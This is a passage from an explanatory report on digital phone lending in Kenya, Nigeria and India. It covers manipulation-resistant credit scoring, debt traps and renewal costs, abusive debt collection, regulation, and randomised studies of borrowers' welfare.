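| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule made its error 23% larger (standard error 5.9 percentage points). The researchers report that the disclosed robust rule's error was 9.3% larger than the secret standard rule's (standard error 4.2 points), a comparison that suits an organisation deciding whether to replace its rule and publish the new one. An earlier draft, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), put this difference at about 8%. Disclosing the robust rule made its error about 11% larger than when it was secret.

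Across all outcomes, the robust rule's advantage after disclosure was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was only 19 cents and could easily have been chance (p = 0.495). The team favoured outcomes where the two rules differed noticeably, so the average benefit is probably larger than it would be for outcomes picked at random.

A bigger limitation is that phone use barely predicted some of the outcomes. For income and intelligence, it explained about 3% of the variation between people, which reduces the typical error by about 1.5% compared with paying everyone the average. Disclosing the standard income rule raised its error by 3.5%, from $3.55 to $3.68. That estimate is imprecise, but if it is right, the disclosed rule did worse than a flat payment would have.

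The model of behaviour was also better at ranking rules than at predicting their errors. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rules, but the actual error was $4.64. People manipulated less, or less effectively, than the model predicted.

How much of this applies to loans is less clear. Participants had a week to respond to each rule and nothing to repay, while borrowers can learn over years, share tips and pay others to help. Lenders often use a cut-off, which gives people just below it a strong reason to manipulate their score and people far above it none. The experiment shows that people respond to a disclosed phone score and that measuring how hard it is to manipulate can improve it. It doesn't show how many defaults a robust credit score would prevent.

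### Choosing a defence

Most lenders keep their scoring rules secret, which seems to work over short periods. When participants in Nairobi didn't know the rule, their behaviour moved in the rewarded direction for only 38.5% of the incentives tested, compared with 75.4% when they did. But the fraudster with 30 SIM cards shows that a determined person can work out a secret rule. The honest seller is then worse off than the fraudster, because they can't learn why the app refused the loan or what would help next time. Secrecy can also conflict with laws such as the EU's data protection regulation, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions.

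Lenders usually keep their models secret and retrain them, but retraining may never settle. To show how badly it can go, Björkegren and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which the best predictor is also the easiest to change. At each retraining, the ordinary model swings between relying heavily on that feature and almost ignoring it. Its squared error is always below 2 on its training data and above 1,000 once people respond, even after 1,000 rounds. The robust method's error is about 7 in both cases. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, retraining came close to the robust method after about four rounds and then got worse, slightly for income and more for intelligence. Such swings also hurt borrowers, since behaviour that earned them a loan one month may count against them the next.

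A lender could instead use only features that are hard to change. This reduces the risk of manipulation but can discard much of the useful information. Average battery level was among the better predictors in Nairobi but also among the easier ones to manipulate. Thin-file borrowers may have little to offer except traces like these. Features that are hard to fake are also often hard to improve. In the experiment, one of the hardest behaviours to change was the share of time spent near the Busara office, which depends largely on where a person lives and works. If a lender marks a seller down for where they live, the seller can do little to raise the score.

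Robust training seems to me the best of these options when a lender has to disclose its rule, because it keeps some of the information in features that are easy to fake. But a trader whose best evidence is a genuinely busy account benefits less from it because other people might fake theirs. Lenders also have to measure how hard each behavior is to fake, which may change when a phone company alters its prices. Asking people to guess is easier but much less accurate. The researchers asked 171 people, mostly online workers in the United States, how Kenyans would respond to various rewards, and the difficulty implied by their guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured difficulty. Even so, in simulations, rules built on these guesses predicted income better than the standard rule did, though they did not predict intelligence better.

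*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) proposes audits as an alternative to giving less weight to features that are easy to fake. The lender chooses how likely it is to detect each kind of faking and what penalty to impose. Suppose a faked record is worth 200 shillings and the lender catches one fake in five. If a borrower who is caught loses the 200 shillings and pays a penalty P, the expected gain from faking is 0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × P, so the penalty must exceed 800 shillings to deter faking. That is a lot for someone seeking a 500-shilling loan, and an auditor who mistakes family transfers for fake sales would impose it on an honest person. The proposal is theoretical, but accurate audits could let honest traders keep full credit for a busy account.

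### When manipulation costs some people more

The lender that wanted sellers with a true turnover of 50,000 shillings could solve its problem by raising the cut-off to 60,000 only because every applicant faced the same cost of inflating turnover. If members of a second group pay 40 shillings for each extra 1,000 of turnover, perhaps because they have fewer friends who can pass money back and forth, they will add at most 5,000.

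| Published cut-off | True turnover needed, low-cost group | True turnover needed, high-cost group |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 40,000 | 45,000 |
| 55,000 | 45,000 | 50,000 |
| 60,000 | 50,000 | 55,000 |

No single cut-off is right for both groups. At 60,000, the lender sorts the low-cost group correctly but turns away good sellers in the high-cost group. At 55,000, it sorts the high-cost group correctly but lets in weak sellers from the low-cost group. Whatever the cut-off, members of the low-cost group need 5,000 less in real turnover to get the same loan.

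Björkegren and colleagues credit Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan's 2019 paper, *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, with extending the theory to cases where manipulating a score is harder for some people than for others. Also in 2019, Milli and colleagues proposed a measure of the harm to qualified people, which they called the social burden. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) describes it as the least effort a qualified person would need to be accepted, whether or not they make that effort.

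This definition counts the cost of qualifying even for people who give up. With a cut-off of 60,000, a high-cost seller with a real turnover of 52,000 would have to spend 320 shillings to qualify. The loan is worth only 200 shillings, so the seller spends nothing and doesn't get it. The 2020 paper instead uses a measure based on actual spending, which would record no cost for this seller, while the social burden is 320 shillings. A low-cost seller with the same turnover would face a burden of 160 shillings, pay it and get the loan.

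Some people can manipulate a score more easily than others, and this can also favour poorer people, who may have more time to spend on small rewards. The Nairobi experiment found large differences between individuals but didn't establish whether poorer people were at a disadvantage. A lender could find out by repeating the random rewards with its own applicants and checking whether ease of manipulation varies with income, sex and type of phone. If one group finds manipulation much harder, the lender could accept other proof of turnover, such as a supplier's receipts, so that genuine traders don't have to make themselves look busier than they are.

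## Recognising and limiting debt traps

A busy mobile-money account may belong to a good trader, someone trying to impress a lender, or someone borrowing from one app to repay another. If the person borrowing to repay runs short of money every month, each new loan only covers the last one and its fee. This is a debt trap, in which a person borrows repeatedly to cover a lasting shortfall, fees accumulate, and the debt never clears. Researchers haven't agreed on when ordinary borrowing becomes a problem. GSMA's *Financial Health Report 2024* (2024) notes that even "overindebtedness", a broader term, has no universally accepted definition.

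A lender can't tell from the number of loans alone whether a borrower is in a debt trap. Suppose two sellers each take twelve 30-day loans of 1,000 shillings in a year, at the 7.5% fee that VoxEU gives for M-Shwari. One buys stock with each loan, sells it for 1,300 shillings, repays 1,075 and keeps 225, which adds up to 2,700 shillings over the year. The other spends the first loan on rent and can only ever find the 75-shilling fee, so each later loan goes towards repaying the one before. Both pay 900 shillings in fees, and a lender that looks only at its own records may see two equally good customers. But the first seller repays from sales and could stop borrowing at any time, while the second has to borrow again as soon as each loan falls due.

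### What renewal costs

If the second seller renews the original loan twelve times and pays the fee at each renewal, the cost is

12 × 75 = 900 shillings

After 360 days the seller has paid 90% of the principal in fees and still owes all 1,000 shillings, with another 75 due when the current loan ends. A seller who can't find the fee either, and borrows that too, owes

1,000 × 1.075¹² ≈ 2,382 shillings

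Small differences in what the seller can pay matter a great deal. The table assumes that the lender accepts part payments and charges 7.5% a month on whatever is left.

| Payment each month | Time to clear the debt | Total fees |
|---|---|---|
| 75 shillings | never | 900 in the first year, and rising |
| 100 shillings | 20 months | 917 |
| 150 shillings | 10 months | 439 |

Many phone loans fall due in a single payment, so a seller who could repay 150 shillings a month may still have to renew the whole loan.

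Even a small shortfall can trap a household in debt. A household that spends 200 shillings more than it earns every month, and borrows each time to cover the shortfall and repay the previous loan, owes about 3,685 shillings after its twelfth loan. Of that, 2,400 shillings paid for things the household needed, and the rest is fees. If the shortfall had lasted only one month, the household could have cleared the debt with 215 shillings. The credit limit ladder makes it possible to keep borrowing this way, because the limit can rise along with the debt.

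### Why a repayment model can miss a debt trap

Suppose a seller borrows 1,000 shillings from lender A. After 30 days the seller borrows 1,075 from lender B to repay A in full, and a month later borrows 1,156 from A to repay B. After a year of this, each lender has a record of six loans repaid on time. The seller's behavioural score has probably risen with both lenders, but the seller now owes more than twice the original sum.

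A model trained to predict repayment of the next loan will tend to rate people who repay one lender by borrowing from another as low risk, because they usually do repay the next loan. They default when one lender lowers their limit or the debt grows beyond what all the lenders together will lend, and whichever lender made the last loan takes the loss. Until then, access to other lenders may even look like a good sign, since people who can borrow elsewhere are less likely to miss a payment. Lenders also see little warning in their income, because renewals bring in fees, and in Malawi late fees kept the lending from losing money.

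Lenders could look for customers who borrow to repay earlier loans. A lender whose app reads text messages can check whether money from another lender arrived in the day before each repayment. Other lenders can still check how soon each customer borrows again and whether the amounts are growing. Neither quick reborrowing nor growing loans are enough evidence alone, because a trader who restocks every Monday also borrows again at once, and a growing business needs larger loans. A customer who shows all three signs for several months is more worrying. Suddenly refusing that customer another loan could cause a default, so offering a longer loan with smaller payments may be better.

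### How many borrowers are struggling

The best recent figures for Kenya come from the Central Bank of Kenya's *2024 FinAccess Household Survey Main Report* (2024), based on interviews with about 21,000 people. Its broad definition of default includes paying late, missing a payment and paying too little. The questions covered all kinds of loan, not only digital ones.

| Borrowers' repayment over the previous 12 months | 2021 | 2024 |
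|---|---|---|
| No default of any kind | 42.6% | 45.9% |
| Paid late or missed a payment | 45.8% | 37.2% |
| Paid nothing | 10.7% | 16.6% |

Slightly fewer borrowers had trouble repaying in 2024, but many more of those who did had paid nothing. The most common way to find money for repayments was to spend less on food, which 63.0% of women and 57.1% of men reported doing. About a fifth of women and a slightly larger share of men sold or gave up belongings. Some borrowers took out another loan. These are signs of hardship, but one bad month can cause them as well as a debt trap.

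In 2017 CGAP, a research group on financial inclusion housed at the World Bank, interviewed about 1,100 digital borrowers in Kenya and 1,000 in Tanzania by phone. In Kenya, 47% had paid late at some point and 12% had defaulted, compared with 56% and 31% in Tanzania. About 14% of digital borrowers in Kenya were repaying more than one digital lender at the time, but the country now has far more lenders. The Standard's *Tale of broke Kenyans borrowing billions to buy food* reports that the chair of the Fintech Alliance of Kenya, an industry body, has also raised concerns about indebtedness from multiple loans.

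India's central bank reported in June 2024 that slightly more than half of people taking out consumer loans already had three other loans outstanding, and more than a third had taken out more than three in six months. Its figures cover ordinary lenders as well as apps. GSMA's *Does digital credit lead to over-indebtedness?* describes a survey in Kenya, Tanzania, Ghana, Côte d'Ivoire and India. In all five countries, people with digital loans were more likely than other borrowers to be in arrears. The loans may have caused the arrears, but people already struggling may also have been more likely to borrow through an app.

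In the clearest description of a debt trap, Citizen Digital's *Why more Kenyans are borrowing to survive* reports on a study that found some Kenyan motorcycle-taxi riders taking new loans just to keep up with old ones. In a separate study of ride-hailing drivers, more than 70% said they had skipped essentials such as food or rent to make repayments. Many of these debts were for motorcycles and smartphones, which require larger loans than a typical first phone loan but also help the drivers earn.

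Other borrowers say the loans help them. In a survey by the research firm 60 Decibels, nine in ten Kenyan customers of the lender Tala reported a better quality of life, and 89% felt more in control of their finances (Ngugi, 2025, *Revealed*). Tala commissioned the survey, which had no comparison group, but its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that most repeat borrowers are trapped. In The Standard's *How tough times force Kenyans to borrow to eat*, the Central Bank says that loans of 7 to 60 days suit emergencies and small firms' working capital but are too small for investments that would raise earnings much. Such loans can help someone through a bad week, but they are unlikely to close a gap between income and spending that recurs every month.

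None of these surveys follows the same borrowers from loan to loan. A credit bureau with complete records could do this and count the people who owed money to one lender or another for a whole year while their total debt grew.

### How scoring data became a collection tool

A lending app that can read a borrower's contact list can turn it into features for its credit model, such as the number of contacts or how many of them are existing customers. The app usually copies the list to the lender's servers. If the borrower later misses a payment, collectors then have the numbers of relatives, friends and perhaps an employer, and can use a call log to see whom the borrower speaks to most. Withdrawing the app's permission then doesn't delete the lender's copy.

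Regulators have confirmed that lenders used contacts in this way. In August 2021 Nigeria's information technology agency fined Soko Lending 10 million naira after finding that it had messaged a borrower's contacts about an unpaid loan. The contacts had no part in the loan and had never agreed to the use of their data. In September 2023 Kenya's data protection regulator fined Mulla Pride, the company behind the apps KeCredit and Faircash, almost 3 million shillings. Mulla Pride had obtained people's names and numbers from third parties, and those people then received threatening calls and messages.

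Some collectors in India sent faked nude pictures of borrowers to the borrowers' contacts. A 2023 BBC investigation found that at least 60 people there had killed themselves after abuse and threats from loan apps.

In the 2024 Kenyan survey, the Central Bank of Kenya found that 35% of respondents complained of unethical practices by digital apps, compared with 1% for banks. The figure for traditional microfinance lenders was 63%, so the problem isn't limited to apps. Percentages this high may come from a small or unusual group of users, and the gap between apps and banks is more informative than either number.

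Abusive collection also distorts the data used to train the next model. When a borrower goes without food or takes another loan to repay and stop the calls to a parent, the software records a success. The number of contacts in a borrower's phone might even predict repayment partly because collectors can shame the borrower in front of more people. A lender that stopped shaming borrowers could then find that its model had been overestimating how many were able to pay.

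### Limits on the loan itself

An affordability check asks whether the borrower can make the payment out of ordinary income:

money available = income − essential spending − payments on other debts

A seller who earns 12,000 shillings a month, spends 10,500 on essentials and repays 900 on other loans has 600 left, which isn't enough to repay 1,075 in one go. Spread over two months at the same rate, the loan would cost about 557 a month, which the seller could just manage. A lender can therefore use an affordability check to change a loan's terms instead of refusing it. But the figures are hard to get, because a seller paid in cash may have no proof of income, and strict document requirements would exclude many of the thin-file borrowers these lenders set out to reach.

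Existing debts are the hardest part of a borrower's finances to check without shared records of live loans. If five lenders report to a bureau once a month, a borrower can take 1,000 shillings from each of them in one afternoon, and no lender will see the other four loans until the next report. A seven-day loan can begin and end between two reports. Faster reporting would fix this, and it would also let reliable borrowers show their record to other lenders. But unless the records show the size of each debt, lenders could also use them to refuse people over trivial sums, as happened with bureau listings in Kenya.

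Fee caps make each renewal cheaper. The usual objection is that they reduce access to credit, and the break-even formula supports it, since a lower fee leaves fewer applicants safe enough to lend to at a profit. Kenya capped interest on bank loans between 2016 and 2019, and its central bank and the International Monetary Fund both found that banks lent less to small businesses as a result. Bank loans are larger and longer than phone loans, but the mechanism is the same. Refusal hurts the trader who would have made 225 shillings on each loan, but it may protect the borrower who would have renewed twelve times.

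The Consumer Protection (Amendment) Bill, 2026, now before Kenya's parliament, would extend the in duplum rule to mobile lenders, according to allAfrica. Once a loan becomes non-performing, the lender could recover only the outstanding principal, interest up to the amount of that principal, and the costs of collection. On a 1,000-shilling debt, the lender could recover at most 2,000 shillings plus costs. This would stop a forgotten loan from growing without limit, but it would do little about renewals. The seller who pays 900 shillings in fees over a year never defaults, so the cap would not apply.

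Another option is a cooling-off period, which lets borrowers change their minds after the money arrives. India requires at least one day, during which the borrower can return the principal and pay only for the time used, although the lender may keep a reasonable processing fee. On the 1,000-shilling loan, one day's share of the fee is 2.50 shillings. Mondaq's *RBI Digital Lending Directions 2025* explains that India previously required at least three days for loans longer than a week. Under either rule, a borrower who has already spent the money on rent can't return it.

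Lenders can also wait before sending the money. In *Too Fast, Too Furious?*, Burlando, Kuhn and Prina used a regression discontinuity to study a digital lender in Mexico and found that doubling the delivery time from ten hours to twenty made default 21% less likely. If 20% of borrowers would otherwise have defaulted, the rate would fall to about 16%. The effect is large and the delay costs the lender almost nothing, but the evidence comes from one lender, and ten more hours can matter a lot to someone who needs medicine.

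### A trial of payment plans in Zambia

All these limits apply before or soon after someone borrows. In *Helping Borrowers Recover from Loan Default*, Burlando, Kuhn and colleagues tested what a lender can do for people who have already defaulted. They worked with a digital lender and randomly divided customers who were 90 to 150 days overdue into four groups. All four groups received the same number of text messages and a new due date four weeks away.

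- One group could repay in four weekly instalments.
- One learned that repaying would make them eligible for another loan.
- One received both offers.
- The comparison group received only reminders to pay.

The trial's registration, *A Second Chance at Financial Inclusion* (Burlando et al., 2024), describes a study in Zambia with a planned sample of 4,500, including 500 people whom the lender would not contact. It also describes the instalment plan, under which someone who owed 1,200 would pay 300 a week. If they missed the first payment, they would pay 400 in each of the remaining three weeks. If they missed the first three, they would again owe the full amount at once.

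The payment plan raised the share who paid anything from 16% to 25%, and made people 41% more likely to clear the debt during the programme, though few did. Much of the improvement came from simply being in touch, since reminders account for up to 69% of the plan's effect on settlement compared with no contact. Adding the eligibility notice to the plan didn't help, and the notice alone had no clear effect on repayment.

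That last result measures the effect of telling people about a second chance. It can't show the effect of the second chance itself, because the lender had just stopped permanently excluding late payers, so people in every group could borrow again if they cleared the debt. Before the trial, 59% of respondents believed that paying late would bar them permanently.

About 80% of those who repaid in full took another loan from the same lender, and about 80% of the new loans in the payment-plan group were repaid. So of every 100 people who cleared their debt under the plan, roughly 64 borrowed and repaid again, and 16 borrowed again but did not repay. This is a good result for the lender, which had more or less written these customers off, but the benefit to borrowers is less clear. The plan did not measurably improve their welfare beyond restoring access to credit, and the eligibility notices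 may have increased stress and made people feel less financially secure. About 17% of the new loans were issued on the day of repayment, which suggests that some people could spare the money only briefly.

The trial also began only when borrowers were 90 days overdue, by which point they had stopped renewing and the lender had lost most of its leverage. Offering instalments to someone on a fourth or fifth renewal might do more to prevent a debt trap, but the trial didn't test that. Burlando and colleagues warn that borrowers who expect an easy plan later may make less effort to pay on time.

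### The rules in Kenya, India and Nigeria

Kenya began regulating digital lenders on 22 April 2022, when rules from the Central Bank of Kenya (2022) took effect. Lenders need a licence, and they may not threaten borrowers or message a borrower's phone contacts about a debt. A lender can lose its licence for charging unreasonable fees or failing to resolve a complaint, according to Spencer West's *A Refresher on the Licensing and Ongoing Compliance Requirements*. The rules don't apply to banks, microfinance banks or savings cooperatives, which have their own laws, so they don't cover bank products such as M-Shwari.

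The Central Bank has since extended the system to other lenders that don't take deposits. In October 2026, Business Daily's *Thugge raises compliance fees for non-deposit-taking credit firms* reported that newly published regulations greatly increase compliance costs and impose a fine of 1 million shillings for paying the annual fee late. TechCabal's *Kenya wants lenders to prove borrowers can repay before approving loans* describes a rule, still in draft, that would require lenders to check income, expenses and existing debts before lending.

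India's rules go further into the design of the loan. The Reserve Bank of India's digital lending directions (2025) require lenders to record each borrower's age, occupation and income before lending. Lenders must report every loan to the credit bureaus, however small or short. They can raise a credit limit only if the borrower asks, and must assess the request first. That rule would stop the credit limit ladder from working as it does in Nairobi. The directions also keep the ban, introduced in 2022, on reading contact lists and call logs.

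India's debt collection rules will become stricter on 1 January 2027. The Reserve Bank of India's *Non-Banking Financial Companies – Responsible Business Conduct* directions (2026) will forbid collectors to harass a borrower's relatives, friends or co-workers, humiliate anyone in public or post a borrower's details on social media. Collectors will be allowed to call or visit only between 8 a.m. and 7 p.m. unless the borrower agrees otherwise, and lenders must record the calls. A lender may disable a phone over an unpaid debt only if the loan paid for that phone. Even then, the lender must wait until the debt is 30 days overdue and leave incoming calls and emergency functions working.

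Nigeria's consumer lending regulations took effect on 21 July 2025, and the regulator gave firms until 5 January 2026 to comply fully (FCCPC, *Digital Lending*, 2025). The regulations ban firms from harassing borrowers or their contacts, sending defamatory messages, or reading contact lists without authorisation (Chambers and Partners, *Fintech 2026*, 2026). They cover loan apps, "buy now, pay later" services and the firms that help run them, with some exceptions for lenders licensed by the central bank (Templars, *The FCCPC Sets Deadline for Registration of Digital Lenders*, 2025). Breaking the rules can cost a firm up to 100 million naira or 1% of its turnover.

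Little direct evidence exists on how well these measures work. Kenya's survey found widespread complaints about apps two years after the 2022 rules began, but it has no earlier figure for comparison. Unlicensed apps are a particular weakness, because a firm already operating illegally is unlikely to obey a ban on reading contacts. In 2021 a working group at India's central bank found about 1,100 lending apps for Indian users and judged roughly 600 of them illegal. India now publishes a list of apps that regulated lenders use, but the central bank doesn't verify what lenders submit, so the list is more useful for spotting unlisted apps than for confirming that listed ones are legitimate.

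The evidence that regulation stifles lending is no stronger. Kenya had licensed 126 digital lenders when it consulted on new rules in 2025 (Business Quest, *Invitation for Comments*), and 281 by October 2026 (Capital FM, *CBK licenses 29 more digital lenders, taking total to 281*, 2026). Outstanding digital loans doubled in the year to June 2026, to 153.8 billion shillings (about $1.18 billion), according to The Rio Times' *Kenya Digital Loan Book Doubles in a Year* (2026). Some of that growth may reflect newly licensed firms entering the statistics. The total also doesn't show whether first-time borrowers with thin files are getting more of the money or existing customers are carrying larger debts.

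## Measuring whether the loans help or harm borrowers

Loan growth and repayment rates don't show whether borrowers are better off than they would have been without a loan. Digital lending in Kenya could double because people want the loans, even if borrowers were getting poorer. Borrowers who repay sometimes skip meals to find the money. A loan that ends in default may still have done some good, for instance by paying for a child's medicine.

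Comparing borrowers with people who didn't borrow doesn't solve the problem, because the two groups usually differ before anyone takes a loan:

observed difference = effect of the loans on borrowers + difference that would have existed anyway

Suppose borrowers earn 9,000 shillings a month and non-borrowers earn 10,000. If the borrowers would have earned only 8,500 without their loans, the loans raised their income by 500 shillings, yet comparing the two groups makes borrowing look harmful. A lender's screening can cause the opposite error by picking people who were already doing well. *Opening the Black Box on the Impact of Inclusive Credit* (Nielsen, Spaven and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research group CGAP, describes how this problem undermined early studies of microcredit (small loans that specialist lenders mostly make in person). Borrowers looked healthier and wealthier, but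 nobody could tell how much of that the loans had caused.

The Mexican study of delivery speed shows that a simple comparison can get the direction of an effect wrong. Each extra hour of waiting was associated with a repayment rate 0.1 percentage points lower, but applications with mistakes may take longer to process, and people who make such mistakes may be less likely to repay anyway. Burlando and colleagues therefore used delays that arose by chance. The lender sent out money in batches, two to four times a day, at times that borrowers didn't know, and an application that just missed a batch took about ten hours longer. Across 11,512 loans, missing a batch raised repayment by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.4.

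The researchers had no record of the batches, so they inferred them from when payments bunched together. They left out loans that arrived within 20 minutes after each estimated deadline, because their method could misclassify them. Changing that window made little difference. The effect was strongest among married borrowers whose money arrived a day later, perhaps because couples had time to discuss how to spend it.

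Borrowers may repay more reliably without being better off. Some people who waited may have borrowed elsewhere in the meantime and used that money to repay, which would have left them with more debt overall. Burlando and colleagues call the effect on borrowers' welfare ambiguous.

### How random approval and cut-offs help

If a lender approves some applicants at random, the approved and refused groups should be alike on average in everything except access to the loan. Any later difference between them, beyond what chance would produce, is then an effect of access. Some approved people never borrow, so researchers compare everyone in one group with everyone in the other. They can then estimate the effect on the people who borrowed because of the approval:

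effect per extra borrower = difference in outcomes / difference in the share who borrowed

This works only if approval makes no difference to people whose borrowing it doesn't change.

A score cut-off can do a similar job without an experiment, as it did in Malawi. Researchers fit one trend line to people below the cut-off and another to people above it, and measure the jump between the lines:

outcome = α + β × (1 if above the cut-off, otherwise 0) + γ₁ × distance from the cut-off + γ₂ × distance × (1 if above, otherwise 0) + error

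The jump is β, and it measures the effect of access only if applicants can't nudge their scores over the line.

### M-Shwari and household shocks in Kenya

Bharadwaj, Jack and Suri (2019), in *Fintech and Household Resilience to Shocks*, applied this method to M-Shwari. The bank scores customers when they open an account and never tells them the score, so they can't aim for the cut-off. The researchers sampled 6,000 people who had opened accounts in early 2015 and scored within about ten points of the cut-off. More than a year and a half later, they reached 4,136 of them by phone. The response rate was almost the same on both sides of the cut-off.

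About 30% of people below the credit score cut-off had taken an M-Shwari loan, because customers could become eligible later by saving. Scoring just above the cut-off raised that share by 24 percentage points. The loans averaged about $4.80, and people borrowed about $40 in total over 18 months. The loans added to their other borrowing rather than replacing it.

About 90% of households had suffered a shock in the previous six months, such as an illness, a lost job or a dead animal. Of those below the cut-off, 68% had given up some spending to cope. Access to M-Shwari lowered this share by 6.3 percentage points (standard error 3.0; 95% confidence interval about 0.4 to 12). Access had no clear effect on total spending, savings or assets. It seemed to make households more likely to spend on education, but once the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested, that result could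 easily be chance.

The main result is fragile too. When Bharadwaj and colleagues used only the nearest half of the scores, the estimate fell to 5.2 points and the standard error rose to 4.4. A simple comparison shows no benefit, since 63.3% of households above the cut-off had cut spending after a shock, compared with 62.8% of those below it. As in Malawi, the size of the effect depends on the trend lines. If the whole benefit went to the extra 24% who borrowed, the effect on them would be about 26 percentage points, which is a lot for loans of $5. Perhaps knowing that they could borrow also helped people who never did.

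### Random approval in Nigeria

*Welfare Effects of Digital Credit* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a smartphone loan in Nigeria. *The Impact of Digital Credit in Developing Economies* (Park, Blumenstock and Robinson, 2022) identifies the lender as Branch. The figures here come from the 2022 draft paper on the trial, *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being*.

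The trial included 46,937 new applicants. The lender approved half of them regardless of their score, unless its fraud checks flagged them, and applied its usual score threshold to the other half. It also set the maximum first loan at random, from 1,000 to 13,000 naira (about $3 to $35). Loans typically lasted 28 days and cost 15–22% a month.

The team surveyed 1,618 applicants after about three months. Among those whose scores were too low for normal approval, automatic approval raised the share who took any loan by 37 percentage points and average borrowing from the lender by about $30. They also borrowed less from friends and family. Their subjective well-being, an index of life satisfaction and answers to a nine-question depression test, rose by 0.281 standard deviations (standard error 0.106). That would move a typical person from the middle of the group to about the 61st percentile.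 Applicants above the threshold showed no change, as expected, since the lender would normally have approved them.

Larger first loans had no clear effect on well-being. The estimated gain is 0.007 standard deviations for each extra 1,000 naira (standard error 0.004). Raising the limit from the smallest to the largest would therefore add about 0.08 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from roughly zero to 0.18, so a modest benefit remains possible.

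The effect of approval is surprisingly large. The draft cites a review in which cash transfers averaging $956, adjusted for local prices, improved mental health by 0.105 standard deviations. The extra borrowing in Nigeria came to only $86, also adjusted for local prices. The researchers suggest that timing matters, because applicants asked for money when they needed it, whereas cash programmes usually choose when to pay. But if only the extra borrowers benefited, each would have gained about 0.76 standard deviations, so I would expect a repeat of the trial to find a smaller effect.

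### Phone data from a Kenyan lender

*Digital Lending and Financial Well-Being* (Chen, Even-Tov and colleagues, 2024) reports much larger economic gains. From April 2018, a Kenyan lender approved a small random sample of applicants its model would have refused. The researchers matched 5,023 of these borrowers with refused applicants who had similar scores and applied at about the same time. They compared each person's first application with another made, on average, about five months later.

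Relative to the refused applicants, borrowers' self-reported monthly income rose by 20.8%, and they became 23.5% more likely to have work. Phone data also showed increases of 14.9% in the average amount of money mentioned per transaction, 26.8% in the number of text messages and 9.4% in the number of cities visited. Earlier research had linked such measures to wealth, but a person can travel more or send more texts without being better off.

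The lender approved some applicants at random, but the researchers could measure income only for people who applied again, so the comparison isn't fully random. Defaulters, whom the loans may have hurt most, are missing because the lender didn't let them reapply. The comparison also leaves out refused applicants whom the lender approved for a loan in the meantime, which may have removed people whose circumstances had improved.

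In a hypothetical example, 100 applicants receive loans and 100 are refused, and the loans have no effect. In each group, monthly income rises by 2,000 shillings for half the people and falls by 2,000 for the other half.

| Group | Who drops out | Who remains | Average change in income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 30 whose income fell, because they default | 50 up, 20 down | +857 |
| Refused applicants | 30 whose income rose, because the lender approves them | 20 up, 50 down | −857 |

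The study would report a gain of about 1,700 shillings from loans that did nothing.

Chen and colleagues partly address this with data that the lender's app collected every month, whether or not people applied again. In 10,155 matched pairs, borrowers still had larger transactions and travelled more after an average of 235 days. This is useful support, but the check still removed refused applicants who later got a loan and missed people who had deleted the app. It also couldn't test the results for income and work, because people reported those only on loan applications, where they have a reason to exaggerate.

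The researchers don't name the lender, but Ngugi (2025), in *Digital loans challenge credit norms, boost income*, identifies it as Tala and reports that *The Accounting Review* has published the study. The lender designed and ran the experiment, then gave the researchers anonymised data. The researchers' universities funded their work. The lender has an obvious interest in the findings. That doesn't make them wrong, but outsiders would need the same data to check whether the missing defaulters explain the gains.

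### Large average harm looks unlikely

The table puts these results beside those from Malawi.

| Loan | Design | Analysed | Main result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Shwari, Kenya | score cut-off | 3,711 households that had a shock | 6.3 points fewer gave up spending | standard error 3.0; weaker with a narrower range of scores |
| Kutchova, Malawi | score cut-off | 3,996 people | 12 points more were satisfied with their finances | simple difference only 5 points |
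| Branch, Nigeria | random approval | 1,611 applicants | well-being up 0.28 standard deviations | standard error 0.11; few applicants surveyed |
| Branch, Nigeria | random first limit | the same | no clear effect on well-being | 0.007 per 1,000 naira; standard error 0.004 |
| Tala, Kenya | random approval, then matching | 5,023 pairs | self-reported income up 20.8% | leaves out defaulters |
| Online lender, Mexico | delivery deadlines | 11,512 loans | repayment up 5.6 points after a ten-hour delay | standard error 2.4; doesn't measure welfare |

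None of the studies that measured welfare found large average harm. This is evidence against the strongest version of the debt-trap argument, that digital loans usually leave borrowers worse off. Park and colleagues reviewed eight studies of digital credit. Three had rigorous results on welfare, and none of those three found statistically significant harm.

A study can miss real harm if its estimates are too imprecise, so the confidence intervals also matter. In Nigeria, loan approval raised an index of financial health by an estimated 0.024 (standard error 0.018), so a fall of more than about 0.01 is unlikely. The index runs from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.70. For M-Shwari, the confidence interval for the effect on total household spending runs from a fall of about 7% to a rise of about 12%.

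The Nigerian researchers' interval for the effect on spending runs from a fall of about 40% to a rise of about 65%, even though they say they can rule out large effects on income and spending. The survey is more informative about financial health and mood than about spending.

The Nigerian data also provide little evidence that new borrowers underestimate how often they will return. On average, applicants put their chance of borrowing from the same lender within 30 days at 62%, but only 42% did. American payday borrowers, by contrast, tend to underestimate how often they will borrow again.

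### What the averages can hide

Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Promise and Harms of Digital Credit* (2024) contrasts the lack of average harm with good descriptive evidence of debt stress, overcharging and abusive collection. Both can be true, because small gains for most borrowers can offset large losses for a few. Suppose 85 of every 100 borrowers gain 300 shillings from their loans and the other 15 lose 1,500 each. The average is a gain of 30 shillings, so even a perfect experiment would show a small average benefit.

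Averages over everyone who could borrow can hide even more. In the M-Shwari study, the largest plausible fall in average spending among all eligible people was 7%. If that fall were concentrated among the extra quarter who borrowed, their spending would have dropped by more than 25%. The data don't suggest that this happened, but they don't rule it out.

A cut-off study also applies only to people near the cut-off. The M-Shwari sample came from a band of scores that contained about 15% of new accounts. The trials in Nigeria and Kenya covered a wider range, but they measured the effect of approving people the lender would normally refuse. None of these studies shows how loans affect a lender's safest customers, who may borrow most often and reach the highest limits.

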